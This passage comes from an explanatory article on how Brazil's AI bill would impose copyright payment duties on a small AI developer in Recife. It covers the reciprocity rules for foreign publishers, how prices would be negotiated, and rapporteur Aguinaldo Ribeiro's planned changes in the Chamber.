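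The bill could also push the company towards foreign articles. The 200 Brazilian publishers qualify for payment, but the 100 foreign ones qualify only if their countries offer Brazilians equivalent rights. Aides to President Lula told O Globo that Brazil could be a pioneer in requiring such payment, which suggests that few countries would meet the condition at first. Foreign articles would then be cheaper to use than Brazilian ones, although foreign publishers could still object under ordinary copyright law. Favouring foreign articles would work against the aim of building models that handle Brazilian subjects well.

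Finally, the company must agree on a price. Its small size should keep the price down, but Article 65 gives only principles for setting it, with no fixed rates. If each of the 200 negotiations took five hours, one employee would need about six months to complete them. A collective licence from the publishers' associations would save most of that time. A sandbox probably would not, because a regulator's power to relax its own rules doesn't extend to waiving a publisher's right to payment.

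The company's other duties look lighter. It would have 23 duties in total, according to ITS Rio's table, including the five on copyright. Seven more apply only if there is systemic risk, which a small specialised model is unlikely to pose.

### What the Chamber may change

The copyright section's fate in the Chamber has been uncertain. In July 2026, the lawyers' institute IAB was considering the possibility that deputies would delete it, the subject of its *Indicação 76/2026* (2026). By November, the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was promising to strengthen it. He told O Globo that his version would explicitly require payment for the use of content in any phase of an AI model's development, and that training and data mining were the hardest part.

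The Senate text already covers training, so the change would matter most if "any phase" included retrieving articles to answer users' questions. That could help publishers who are losing readers to AI summaries. Ribeiro planned to meet Gomes the following week to agree on wording that both houses could accept. His promise covers when developers must pay, but not how the company in Recife would find the owners or calculate what it owes them.
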